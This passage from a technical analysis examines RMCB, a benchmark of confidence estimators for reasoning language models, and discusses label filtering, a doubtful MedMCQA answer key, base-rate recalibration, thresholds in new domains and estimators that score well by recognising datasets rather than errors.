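The estimators differ mainly in what they take as input. ETTIN feeds the question and the whole reasoning text to a small text model with 17 million parameters. ETTIN-HGA uses the same text but also estimates whether each step is right, and gives more weight to steps that look reliable. Three of the others in the table use the answering model's activations, and TLCC-CONV uses statistics on its token probabilities. For stated confidence, the answering model picks one of ten phrases after it answers, from "almost no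 chance" to "almost certain".

| Estimator | Input | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTIN | Text | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| ETTIN-HGA | Text, divided into steps | 0.670 | 0.148 |
| GNN-SB-GraphSAGE | Activations from every step | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| SFHS-Conv | Activations from every step | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| TLCC-CONV | Token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Stated confidence | None | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| PHSV | Activations from the last step | 0.598 | 0.197 |

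These are averages over the six test sets, weighted equally, and then over the six answering models. The estimator with the best AUROC, 0.672, does better than guessing, but a hospital or bank could not rely on it to pick out the answers that need checking.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe a trade-off between discrimination and calibration as their central finding, because ETTIN has the best AUROC and ETTIN-HGA has the best ECE. The evidence for this is thin, since ETTIN-HGA's AUROC is only 0.002 lower than ETTIN's, while each estimator's AUROC varies by 0.03 to 0.04 across answering models. In practice, ETTIN-HGA is about as good as any other estimator on both measures.

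The averages hide large differences between datasets. The next table has the scores for Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, the smallest of the answering models.

| Test set | ETTIN-HGA: AUROC | ETTIN-HGA: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | Stated confidence: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.771 | 0.058 | 0.646 | 0.199 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.753 | 0.053 | 0.625 | 0.171 |
| MATH | 0.694 | 0.038 | 0.619 | 0.225 |
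| FinQA | 0.603 | 0.130 | 0.521 | 0.339 |
| LegalBench | 0.525 | 0.071 | 0.497 | 0.273 |
| MedMCQA | 0.497 | 0.285 | 0.507 | 0.405 |

On LegalBench, ETTIN-HGA is fairly well calibrated but barely better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its low ECE on MATH is also not very informative, because Phi-4-mini got 92% of the answers right, so an estimator can score well there by being confident about everything. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues used ETTIN-HGA's scores to label answers right or wrong, it caught less than 1% of Phi-4-mini's wrong MATH answers.

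Sharing a subject with the training data does not seem to help much. Averaged over all six answering models, ETTIN-HGA has an AUROC of 0.728 on MATH and 0.604 on LegalBench, whose subjects match the training data, but 0.783 on MMLU-Pro, which mixes many subjects. ETTIN-HGA also ranked legal answers no better than the models' stated confidence did, which averages 0.604 on LegalBench too, even though its training data included a law exam set. The comparison across datasets is rough, because part of the MMLU-Pro score may come from telling easy subjects from hard ones.

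### No separate out-of-domain test, and no baseline

None of RMCB's six test sets is clearly out of domain as a whole, although Khanmohammadi and colleagues say they cover both in-domain and out-of-domain settings. Parts of MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard are out of domain, however. MMLU-Pro has 3,056 questions in engineering, psychology, philosophy, computer science and history, none of which is the subject of a training set. BIG-Bench Hard has 928 questions on recommending films, recognising sarcasm, spotting translation errors and picking the funniest alteration of a name. A separate score on these questions would be a reasonable out-of-domain test, but RMCB reports results by dataset, which averages them with questions on familiar subjects. RMCB's code and labels are public, and the data include a category for each of these questions, so another team could retrain the estimators and score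 the categories separately.

A larger problem is that RMCB has no in-distribution result to compare with. The transfer gap is a subtraction:

transfer gap = score on new questions from the training datasets − score on the new datasets

ETTIN's AUROC on the six test sets is 0.672. If it scored 0.85 on new questions from GSM8K, MedQA and the other training sets, it lost 0.18 in the move to new datasets and needs more varied training data. If it scored 0.68, it lost almost nothing but was weak to begin with, and it needs better inputs or a better design. Khanmohammadi and colleagues list 15 tables of detailed results, but all of them cover the six test sets, so they don't include the score needed to tell which case applies.

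RMCB held back 20% of the training answers, but used them to choose among up to 100 configurations of each estimator and to decide when to stop training. An estimator's score on those answers would be too high, because its configuration was chosen partly for happening to suit them. A fresh sample would be better, and easy to get for most of the training sets. For example, CommonsenseQA 2.0, one of the general sets, has 14,343 questions, and RMCB uses 1,000 of them.

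Without this baseline, RMCB can show which estimator does best on the new datasets, but not how much the change of datasets hurt any of them. The low scores on LegalBench therefore don't prove that transfer failed, because legal answers may be hard to judge even for an estimator trained on LegalBench.

### Dropped outputs and generation settings

The labels also have problems. Khanmohammadi and colleagues dropped about 6.5% of all outputs, mostly because they were empty or the model had repeated itself in a loop. They limited every output to 4,096 tokens, although all six models can handle at least 32,000. Hard questions are more likely to need long answers or send a model into a loop, so these choices probably affect them most.

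The MATH results show how much this matters:

| Answering model | Answers kept, of 5,000 | Right answers | Right, as a share of answers kept | Right, as a share of all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 4,560 | 4,179 | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,384 | 4,122 | 94% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4,489 | 4,241 | 94% | 85% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 4,784 | 4,040 | 84% | 81% |
| QwQ-32B | 4,813 | 4,177 | 87% | 84% |
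| Magistral-Small | 4,589 | 193 | 4% | 4% |

QwQ-32B gave more right answers in mathematics than Qwen3-8B, a model a quarter of its size, but Qwen3-8B has clearly higher accuracy among the answers kept. Excluding Magistral, the models solved between 81% and 85% of the full set, and most of the difference in their accuracy on the kept answers comes from how many unsuccessful outputs the researchers removed. The base rate that an estimator has to match therefore depends partly on the filter. A user who deploys Qwen3-8B with the same settings would get all 5,000 outputs, including the 616 that RMCB leaves out.

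Other datasets lost more answers. Only 78% of Phi-4-mini's MMLU-Pro answers remained, compared with 97% of QwQ-32B's, so the question sets for the two models' estimators differed noticeably. The training data included just 639 of Qwen3-8B's 1,000 answers to LEXam, the only legal training set.

Some of the published scores also suggest that different estimators for the same model were tested on different sets of answers. If an estimator classes every answer as right, its accuracy equals the base rate of right answers. Two estimators did nearly that on Qwen3-8B's MATH answers, but a probe that reads only the prompt had an accuracy of 94.5%, while a logistic regression on probe scores from each step had 80.4%. Those accuracies should be almost equal if both estimators were tested on the same answers. The regression's AUROC on MATH is 0.849, compared with 0.670 for ETTIN-HGA, but its task may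 have been easier if its test data contained more failed outputs. The higher score therefore shouldn't be treated as evidence of a better estimator.

Magistral did well on multiple-choice questions, getting 87% of ARC and 72% of MedQA right, but poorly on questions that require a number, getting only 14% of GSM8K and 3% of FinQA right. Phi-4-mini, both Qwen3 models and EXAONE-Deep scored 94% to 97% on GSM8K.

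A likely cause is the frequency penalty, a setting that discourages repetition by lowering a token's score each time it appears. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a penalty of 1.5 for Magistral, which they say follows its developers' recommendations. After a digit has appeared six times, its score is down by 6 × 1.5 = 9, which divides its odds by e⁹, or about 8,100. A written calculation uses the same ten digits repeatedly, so a strong penalty can force the model to write a wrong digit or switch to words.

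The step labels fit this explanation. GPT-5-nano found no result in 63% of Magistral's steps on GSM8K, compared with 30% on MedQA. However, Phi-4-mini got 97% of GSM8K right despite a frequency penalty of 0.8 and a second penalty on any token already used. Rerunning Magistral without the penalty would show whether the penalty is the cause.

Whatever the cause, the "wrong" labels on these answers don't reflect ordinary mistakes in mathematics. An estimator trained on them can learn that Magistral fails whenever the answer is a number. That rule works very well on RMCB's MATH and FinQA questions but would be useless if Magistral were run with working settings. The problem also affects the headline results. Magistral's stated confidence has an average ECE of 0.557 because it stayed high on answers that were nearly all wrong. Without Magistral, the average ECE of stated confidence falls from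 0.279 to 0.223.

Marking is another possible source of error, because GPT-5-nano judged the open-ended answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues support this method by citing earlier work in which GPT-4's judgements differed from people's by 4.5% on average. That work tested a different model, and they acknowledge the lack of expert marking as a limitation. The method suits GSM8K, where the answer is one number, but it is harder to trust on LEXam's open questions, where the judge has to compare a whole legal analysis with a full exam answer and mark it right or wrong.

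### The MedMCQA answer key

All six answering models seem to be guessing on MedMCQA. They got between 23% and 29% of the questions right, and blind guessing would get 25% because each question has four options. Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-14B scored 32% and 83% on MedQA, but 23% and 29% on MedMCQA.

The estimators did no better. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that nearly all of them produced flat calibration curves, meaning that high-confidence answers were right no more often than low-confidence ones. Average AUROCs were mostly between 0.51 and 0.53. The researchers treat MedMCQA as exceptionally challenging, but it would be odd if a model that gets 83% of one medical exam right knew nothing useful for another.

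A faulty answer key would explain all of this. RMCB uses MedMCQA's test split, which according to Hugging Face contains 6,150 questions from the entrance exams of the All India Institutes of Medical Sciences. According to SourcePulse's *medmcqa*, a summary of the dataset's code repository, the developers withhold the test answers and researchers have to submit their predictions through an online form. This has some indirect support, since MedMCQA's own website refers people who want to submit a model to that repository, and the testing tool described in EvalScope's *med mcqa* uses the validation split instead of the test split.

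If the answers are not public, RMCB's labels for these questions must come from something else. Khanmohammadi and colleagues took each answer from a field that stores the correct option as a number, and converted the number to a letter. Developers who withhold answers can keep this field and fill it with a placeholder such as −1. In Python, using −1 to pick from the list A, B, C, D returns the last item, so every question would have the answer D. This example only illustrates how a script could produce a complete set of labels from missing answers without an error message.

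Arbitrary labels would produce the pattern in RMCB. Suppose the key is a random letter for each question. Whatever the model answers, it has a one in four chance of matching the key. Answers with a confidence of 0.9 are then "right" 25% of the time, and so are answers with a confidence of 0.3. The calibration curve is flat, the expected AUROC is 0.5, and an estimator that is always more confident than 0.25 has an ECE of

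ECE = mean confidence − 0.25

ETTIN-HGA's average ECE on MedMCQA is 0.487, and the models' average accuracy is 0.26. If ETTIN-HGA was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 0.75, which would be sensible for models that get 67% to 83% of MedQA right, as four of the six do. The estimator may have been reasonably well calibrated to the true answers, but nobody could check this.

An answer key that repeats one letter would have nearly the same effect, because a model's accuracy would be the share of questions on which it chose that letter. Such a key could also explain why some AUROCs are slightly above 0.5, if the estimators tend to score answers with that letter slightly higher.

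The near-chance scores are a fact. The withheld answers rest on a second-hand summary, and the faulty key is an inference from the two. Until someone checks, it seems safest to leave MedMCQA out of any conclusion about medical transfer, and to recalculate the averages without it. For ETTIN-HGA's ECE, this gives

(6 × 0.148 − 0.487) / 5 = 0.080

so the best calibration result in RMCB would be almost twice as good. ETTIN's AUROC would rise from 0.672 to about 0.70.

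Khanmohammadi and colleagues have released the models' answers along with the labels, so anyone can check the answer key by counting how often each letter appears among the MedMCQA answers marked right. If they are all the same letter, the key is a placeholder. If they vary, a doctor could mark the models' answers to a sample of questions. RMCB could also replace the test split with MedMCQA's 4,183 validation questions, which have a usable key.

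## Why ranking can transfer when calibration does not

Even with a sound answer key, an estimator's ECE can rise on a new dataset without the estimator becoming worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The answering model may get fewer of the new questions right, which alone can make previously good probabilities wrong without changing the order in which the estimator ranks the answers.

### Rescaling the scores

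AUROC depends on how the scores order pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If every score s is replaced with g(s), where g is strictly increasing, every pair keeps its order and every tie stays a tie, so AUROC doesn't change. ECE compares the scores with the share of right answers, so the same replacement usually changes it. For example, if 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right, squaring the scores turns 0.9 into 0.81 and creates a gap of 0.09 between the score and the share of right answers.

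Developers can repair calibration without changing the ranking by applying a strictly increasing function to the scores. Platt scaling, a common method, takes the log-odds of each score, ln(s / (1 − s)), multiplies them by a, adds b and converts the result back to a probability, with a and b chosen to fit a set of labelled answers. Temperature scaling is the same method with b = 0. Both are strictly increasing as long as a is positive. Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing because it can map different scores to the same probability, and the resulting ties can change the AUROC.

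Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a linear probe on answers from Gemma-2-2b, a small open model. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. On new questions from the same datasets, the probe had an AUROC of 0.88 but an ECE of 0.22, because its probabilities were too low. Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.006 and left the AUROC at 0.88.

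This argument applies to new scores for the same answers. A new domain has new answers, which the estimator may rank less accurately. So the argument shows only that ranking can transfer when calibration does not, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

### The least ECE a given base rate allows

The gap between an estimator's mean confidence and the answering model's accuracy sets a minimum for ECE. Let group k hold nₖ of the n answers, with mean confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ. Then

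ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |cₖ − aₖ| ≥ |Σ (nₖ / n) × (cₖ − aₖ)| = |mean confidence − accuracy|

The inequality holds because overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another in the middle expression, but not in ECE. The two sides are equal when all the gaps have the same sign. The Sorted estimator from the ten-answer example has its minimum ECE, 0.33, with ten bands. Its ECE is higher with twenty because the finer bands separate underconfident answers from overconfident ones.

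In RMCB's finance datasets, Phi-4-mini got half of its TAT-QA answers right but only about a quarter of its FinQA answers. The table gives the scores of an estimator that always outputs 0.50.

| Dataset | Right answers | Base rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-QA | 371 of 747 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| FinQA | 256 of 979 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

This estimator cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so its ECE of zero on TAT-QA took no skill, and the rise to 0.24 on FinQA reflects only a harder test set. An estimator that always outputs 0.26 would have an ECE of zero on FinQA, lower than ETTIN-HGA's 0.130, even though ETTIN-HGA ranks the answers somewhat better than chance.

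Real systems can get a low ECE in much the same way. When Alves and Vermeersch had Gemma state its confidence in each answer, the ECE was 0.07, a third of the probe's ECE before Platt scaling. But most of the stated confidences were close to the base rate of 81%, and the AUROC was only 0.57.

Calibration can fail on a new dataset even when the base rate is unchanged. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, give an example in which half the answers have a score of 0.25 and half have a score of 0.75. On one dataset, 25% of the lower-scored answers and 75% of the higher-scored answers are right, so the calibration is perfect. On another, these shares are swapped. The base rate is 0.5 on both, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.5. The AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the ranking fails too.

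### Correcting for a new base rate

An analyst who knows the new base rate can often correct the probabilities. Suppose an estimator gives a score of 0.8 to 40 of every 100 right answers and 10 of every 100 wrong ones. On a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 40 of every 50 answers with that score are right, so 0.8 is the correct probability. A second dataset has 26 right answers and 74 wrong ones. If the same proportions get that score, it goes to 10.4 right answers and 7.4 wrong ones, so the corrected probability is 10.4 / 17.8 = 0.58.

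Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p), and the correction multiplies them by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones:

new odds = old odds × [new base rate / (1 − new base rate)] / [old base rate / (1 − old base rate)]

A score of 0.8 has odds of 4. Adjusting it from TAT-QA to FinQA gives odds of 4 × (0.26 / 0.74) / (0.50 / 0.50) = 1.405, which is a probability of 1.405 / 2.405 = 0.58. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.26. This adjustment is the same as Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −1.05. Temperature scaling cannot make it, because it never moves a score across 0.5.

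The rule assumes that right answers have the same distribution of scores in both datasets, and that wrong answers do too. Statisticians call this label shift, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes using the same ratio of new to old frequencies to update a classifier's probabilities. Under label shift, AUROC does not change, because it depends on how the scores of right and wrong answers are distributed, not on how many there are of each. A harder dataset can therefore make calibration much worse without affecting how well the scores rank answers.

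The new base rate is usually unknown, but an analyst can estimate it without labels. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) builds on a method that starts with the old base rate, corrects every score, takes the mean corrected score as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate converges. The method also assumes that the scores were calibrated on the old dataset.

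### When the correction fails

Label shift is plausible when a new dataset produces the same kinds of mistakes in different proportions, but not when it produces different kinds of mistakes. An estimator trained on arithmetic errors might give wrong answers low scores because the working is muddled. If the model's typical mistake on the new dataset is to take a figure from the wrong row of a table, the working can be tidy, and the wrong answers will then get high scores.

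Alves and Vermeersch's results show a mild case of this. They applied their probe, unchanged, to six other question-answering datasets, on which Gemma's accuracy was 65% instead of 81%. Among answers with a score of at least 0.5, the share that were right fell from 95% to 88%. The odds rule predicts most of that fall from the base rate alone:

19 × (0.65 / 0.35) / (0.81 / 0.19) = 8.3, which is a probability of 0.89

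Yet the score distributions changed. The probe gave 76% of right answers a score of at least 0.5 on the original datasets but only 63% on the new ones, and its average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.82. So an accurate correction at one threshold is weak evidence that label shift holds.

Afrin and Shihab tested the correction more widely, using eight small language models and eight domains that included mathematics, code and summarisation. Each model stated the probability that another model's answer was right. This gave 448 transfers from one domain to another. Under artificial label shift, the version of the correction that needs no labels cut the average Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. Between real domains, it made the Brier score worse in 49% of transfers.

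Correcting for the true base rate may still not restore calibration. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines classifiers that predict, partway through a programming task, whether an AI agent will succeed or fail. Cao applied them to agents absent from the training data and corrected for each agent's actual success rate. Large gaps between confidence and outcomes remained in two cases, 0.14 for predictions that GPT-5-mini would succeed and 0.11 for predictions that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail. Differences between most pairs of agents were small, so the problem was not general.

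The correction does not help if the ranking collapses. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely options. For Qwen2.5-32B, this had an AUROC of 0.781 on MedQA, where the model got 72% of questions right. On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions with ten options, accuracy was 15% and the AUROC was 0.506. Five correction methods, some of which also changed the order of the scores, raised the AUROC to 0.507 at best. The paper describes the MedQA signal as "well calibrated", but AUROC measures discrimination, so the drop on MedXpertQA is a loss of ranking.

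### Words instead of numbers

Phrases such as "fairly certain" show both kinds of failure. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) gave each phrase a probability equal to the share of training answers containing it that were right. GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, and 20 were right, so the phrase counted as a confidence of 0.645. Across seven models, the average ECE was 0.082 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.177 on other datasets. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number gave an ECE of 0.166, so the phrases lost their advantage when the dataset changed.

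Part of that loss comes from the base rate. The accuracy of answers with a given phrase tracked the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. But the order of the phrases by accuracy was also unstable, which a base-rate correction cannot fix. A phrase that marked a model's most reliable answers on one dataset often did not on the next, and the average rank correlation between datasets was only 0.21. The correlation was also 0.21 when Liu and colleagues kept only phrases with at least 100 uses, so the instability does not seem to come from rare phrases, whose accuracy is hard to measure.

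*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Calibrating a model's verbal confidence on any one of three datasets lowered the average calibration error on all three. Calibrating on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, reduced the error on SQuAD 2.0 by 0.149, slightly more than calibrating on SQuAD 2.0 itself (0.137). This is most likely because the models were overconfident on every dataset, so lowering their confidence helped on all of them. The same adjustment would increase the error on an easy dataset where a model is underconfident.

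### Thresholds in a new domain

Many users only compare each probability with a threshold they have chosen, accepting the answers above it and sending the rest to a person. A threshold depends on the values of the scores, so it can fail in a new domain even if the ranking there is perfect.

In some failures, the threshold accepts too many wrong answers. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold to keep the error rate among Qwen3-4B's accepted answers below 10% on ARC-Challenge. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised that rate from 7.3% to 20.3%, even on questions from the same dataset. A new threshold lowered it to 6.7%, but the share of questions the model answered fell from 67% to 36%.

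A threshold can also be too strict. Llama-3.1-8B could answer about 70% of ARC-Challenge questions within the 10% limit, but only 29% with a threshold set on the harder MMLU-Pro. For two other models, the MMLU-Pro threshold rejected every answer.

If an estimator ranks answers less well on new datasets, choosing a new threshold cannot fix the ranking. Alves and Vermeersch's probe could accept 62% of answers at 95% accuracy on its original datasets, but only 21% on the six new ones, even with the best threshold for those answers. It was still by far the most useful method, since the next best could accept only 0.4%.

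Some reports of failed thresholds mostly reflect the choice of metric. *HalluScan* (2026) tested thresholds for detecting hallucinations, or made-up content, in several domains. It used F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations with the share of hallucinations that are flagged. Thresholds from domains with many hallucinations scored 0.82 to 0.85 on similar domains but 0.06 on commonsense questions. Hallucinations made up 93% of the answers in the scientific domain and 2.5% of the commonsense answers. Flagging every answer would therefore give an F1 of 0.96 in science and 0.05 in commonsense, so the gap in the thresholds' scores is little evidence of the detector's quality.

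Other thresholds do transfer. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), thresholds for judging individual claims scored within 0.028 of those tuned on the target dataset. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports error rates close to the intended ones after moving thresholds from LongFact to FactScore. Both datasets test the facts in long answers, which may be why the scores kept similar meanings. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that a probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. But it compared the probes at equal abstention rates, which mainly tests ranking.

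### How many labels recalibration takes

The simplest remedy is to label some answers from the new domain and recalibrate. Afrin and Shihab tried this with only 16 labels. Temperature scaling on these labels lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, but worsened the score in 9% of transfers. Platt scaling with labels from the old domain lowered the average to 0.362 and worsened the score in 34% of transfers.

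The judges were so overconfident that almost any method of pulling their scores toward 0.5 would have helped, and always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. Using target labels was only slightly better than using a temperature fitted on all the other domains, which gave a Brier score of 0.251. Sixteen labels removed most of the harm from extreme scores, but they did not produce a useful estimator, because the average AUROC was still 0.61.

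Setting a threshold with a guarantee takes more labels. Salem and colleagues wanted 95% confidence that the error rate was below 10%. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted answers would be 0.9ⁿ. That chance is 7% for 25 answers, above the 5% limit, and first drops below 5% at 29. The table shows how much of ARC-Challenge Llama could answer when the threshold came only from labelled ARC questions.

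| Labelled target questions | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
| 500 | 70% |

With 50 labels, the new threshold was no better than the one from MMLU-Pro. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a finding that 50 labels recover most of the lost calibration. That is compatible with this table, because fitting one or two numbers takes less data than guaranteeing an error rate. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) also found that a handful of labelled examples was too few to choose a threshold directly. A model trained to predict from such examples how accuracy varies with the threshold did much better.

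### Does recalibration still count as transfer?

Researchers disagree about whether a transfer test should allow labels from the target domain. In the blog post *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) argues that it must. Jev is a commercial classifier whose developer advertises calibrated probabilities for any task. Two companies can define spam in the same way but receive different mixes of email. Jev gives both the same probability for the same message, so according to Molas it may be calibrated for one and not for the other. Molas recommends treating the outputs as scores and fitting Platt scaling to a few hundred of the user's own labels.

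This argument holds for imperfect estimators but does not rule out calibration without target labels. If an estimator gave the true probability of a correct answer for every input, it would be calibrated on any mix of those inputs. For example, an estimator that lowers its confidence by the right amount on harder questions needs no correction when a dataset contains more of them. Calibration without target labels is therefore a demanding but reasonable test of what an estimator has learned.

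Without labels from the target domain, no method can guarantee calibration there. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a target dataset in which every answer looks the same to the estimator, and either 25% or 75% of the answers are right. Without labels, any method has to output the same probability in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. Methods that avoid labels therefore have to rely on assumptions. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains the answering model on the target questions and treats the model's most common answer to each one as correct. This improved calibration in the paper's experiments, but it would be risky on MedXpertQA, where She and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B often repeated the same wrong answer.

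A method described as needing "no additional labels" can still use some labels. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) uses no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt, but those are labelled examples from the target task.

Researchers can resolve much of the disagreement by reporting results before and after recalibration, along with the number of target labels used. Strictly increasing recalibration does not change AUROC, so claims about ranking do not depend on which side is right. The results before recalibration show whether calibration transfers, and the results after it show how few target labels a user needs to repair it.

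A constant confidence equal to the new base rate can achieve a low ECE, so a low ECE after recalibration is not enough to show that an estimator is useful. A better check is to compare the estimator's Brier score with that of the constant, on answers not used for recalibration. For Phi-4-mini on FinQA, the constant's Brier score is 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19, and a recalibrated estimator has to score lower than that to be worth using.

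## When an estimator recognises the dataset instead of the error

When a test set mixes easy and hard datasets, an estimator can outperform a constant confidence value without being able to detect errors. It can score well by identifying which dataset a question comes from and giving every answer in that dataset the same confidence.

Suppose a test set combines two datasets of 100 questions each. The answering model gets 90 right in the first and 30 in the second. An estimator outputs 0.9 for every answer in the first and 0.3 for every answer in the second. Together the datasets have 120 right and 80 wrong answers, which make 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

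| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Score of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | First dataset | 900 | Tied |
| Second dataset | Second dataset | 2,100 | Tied |
| First dataset | Second dataset | 6,300 | Higher |
| Second dataset | First dataset | 300 | Lower |

AUROC = (6,300 + ½ × 3,000) / 9,600 = 0.81

Within each dataset, the estimator gives every answer the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. The other pooled scores also look good. The ECE is zero, and the Brier score is (0.09 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.15, compared with 0.24 for a constant equal to the overall base rate of 0.6. Yet the estimator doesn't help find the ten errors in the first dataset.

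### Pairs within and between datasets

The same count works for any number of datasets. Let dataset i have Rᵢ right answers and Wᵢ wrong ones, out of R and W in total. Let Aᵢⱼ be the chance that a random right answer from dataset i has a higher score than a random wrong answer from dataset j, with ties counting half. Then

pooled AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Rᵢ / R) × (Wⱼ / W) × Aᵢⱼ

The terms with i = j are the ordinary AUROCs within each dataset, and the rest compare answers from different datasets. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on clinical prediction models, gives this formula for two groups of patients.

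In the example, only 31% of the pairs come from the same dataset. If K datasets have the same size and base rate, that share is 1/K, so with ten datasets, 90% of the pairs in the pooled AUROC come from different datasets.

Pooling can also make a good estimator look bad. Suppose another estimator scores right answers 0.2 and wrong ones 0.1 in the first dataset, and right answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8 in the second. It ranks answers perfectly within each dataset, but it orders only 3,300 of the 9,600 pairs correctly, so its pooled AUROC is 0.34. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) warns about this case.

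Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives an artificial example in which a variable has an AUROC of 0.73 over a whole map but 0.47 and 0.50 in the map's two parts.

Real detectors show the effect as well. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) used RAGTruth, a set of texts that six language models wrote from source material and people annotated for unsupported content. Its test set has 900 texts each for answering questions, summarising, and describing data in words. MiniCheck, a model that checks a text against its source, had an AUROC of 0.663 on the three tasks pooled, but only 0.490 to 0.605 on the individual tasks.

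Rathmayr and colleagues' own probes, trained on RAGTruth, lost less. Their pooled AUROCs were 0.879 to 0.894, compared with 0.858 to 0.880 on two of the tasks and 0.770 to 0.838 on summaries. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because a probe can score better by detecting which model wrote a text. GPT-4 wrote unsupported content in 9% of its texts, while weaker models did so in more than half of theirs.

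### Controls for the shortcut

An estimator can also rely on groups smaller than a dataset, such as subjects, topics or single questions. Controlling for each of these tests a different explanation for a good score.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| AUROC within each dataset | The estimator only tells datasets apart |
| Baseline that outputs the base rate of each dataset or category | The estimator only tells datasets or subjects apart |
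| Baseline that uses the question but not the answer | The estimator only judges how hard the question is |
| Probe fed only the question's nouns and names | The estimator only reacts to the topic |
| Probe on a different model's activations | The signal is not specific to the answering model |

Khanmohammadi and colleagues already applied the first control in RMCB by averaging the AUROCs of the six test sets instead of pooling the answers. If every RMCB test question had a usable answer, a baseline that output only Qwen3-8B's base rate on each dataset would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.71. That is higher than the best average AUROC in RMCB, 0.672, although the baseline cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one within any dataset. Without MedMCQA, whose answer key is in doubt, the baseline's pooled AUROC would be about 0.63.

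This baseline uses base rates from the test labels, which no estimator would have on a new dataset. Its pooled AUROC is the highest that an estimator could reach by recognising the dataset alone. An estimator without those labels can still score above chance by guessing the base rate from the answer format.

The first two controls also apply to categories within a dataset, such as the subjects in MMLU-Pro.

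A question-only baseline tests for a finer version of the shortcut. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict its own results on MMLU. Its AUROC was 0.835 with the question and the response, and 0.756 with the question alone. The question alone was therefore enough for about three quarters of the improvement over guessing (0.256 of 0.335). *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) proposes a measure of this effect and finds that, after controlling for it, models' awareness of their own knowledge contributes much less than earlier papers reported.

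Researchers can remove the question's contribution entirely by comparing answers to the same question. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, generated ten answers per question and computed an AUROC from pairs of answers to the same question. An estimator that gives all ten answers the same score gets an AUROC of 0.5. The table shows results for three trained detectors on Qwen2.5-7B's answers. LOTUS is the paper's own method.

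| Detector | TruthfulQA, pooled | TruthfulQA, same question | TyDiQA-GP, pooled | TyDiQA-GP, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.775 | 0.678 | 0.799 | 0.827 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.854 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.819 |
| LOTUS | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.879 | 0.881 |

All three lose some of their score on TruthfulQA, HARP the most. They lose almost nothing on TyDiQA-GP, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer. The passages may make the questions more equal in difficulty, so a detector would gain less from recognising hard ones.

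In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested how well a question's topic alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They reduced each question to its names and nouns and put these in a sentence beginning "This text discusses". They then ran the answering model on that sentence and trained probes on the resulting activations to predict whether the model would get the original question right. On TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH, these probes kept about three quarters of the original probes' improvement over guessing. On Mintaka, another set of factual questions, they kept 54%.

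In MATH, a word such as "eigenvalue" indicates the topic, and some topics are harder than others. The probes had an AUROC of about 0.49 on GSM1K, a set of school word problems in which words such as "savings account" don't indicate how hard the calculation is.

### Does a model's own activity reveal more?

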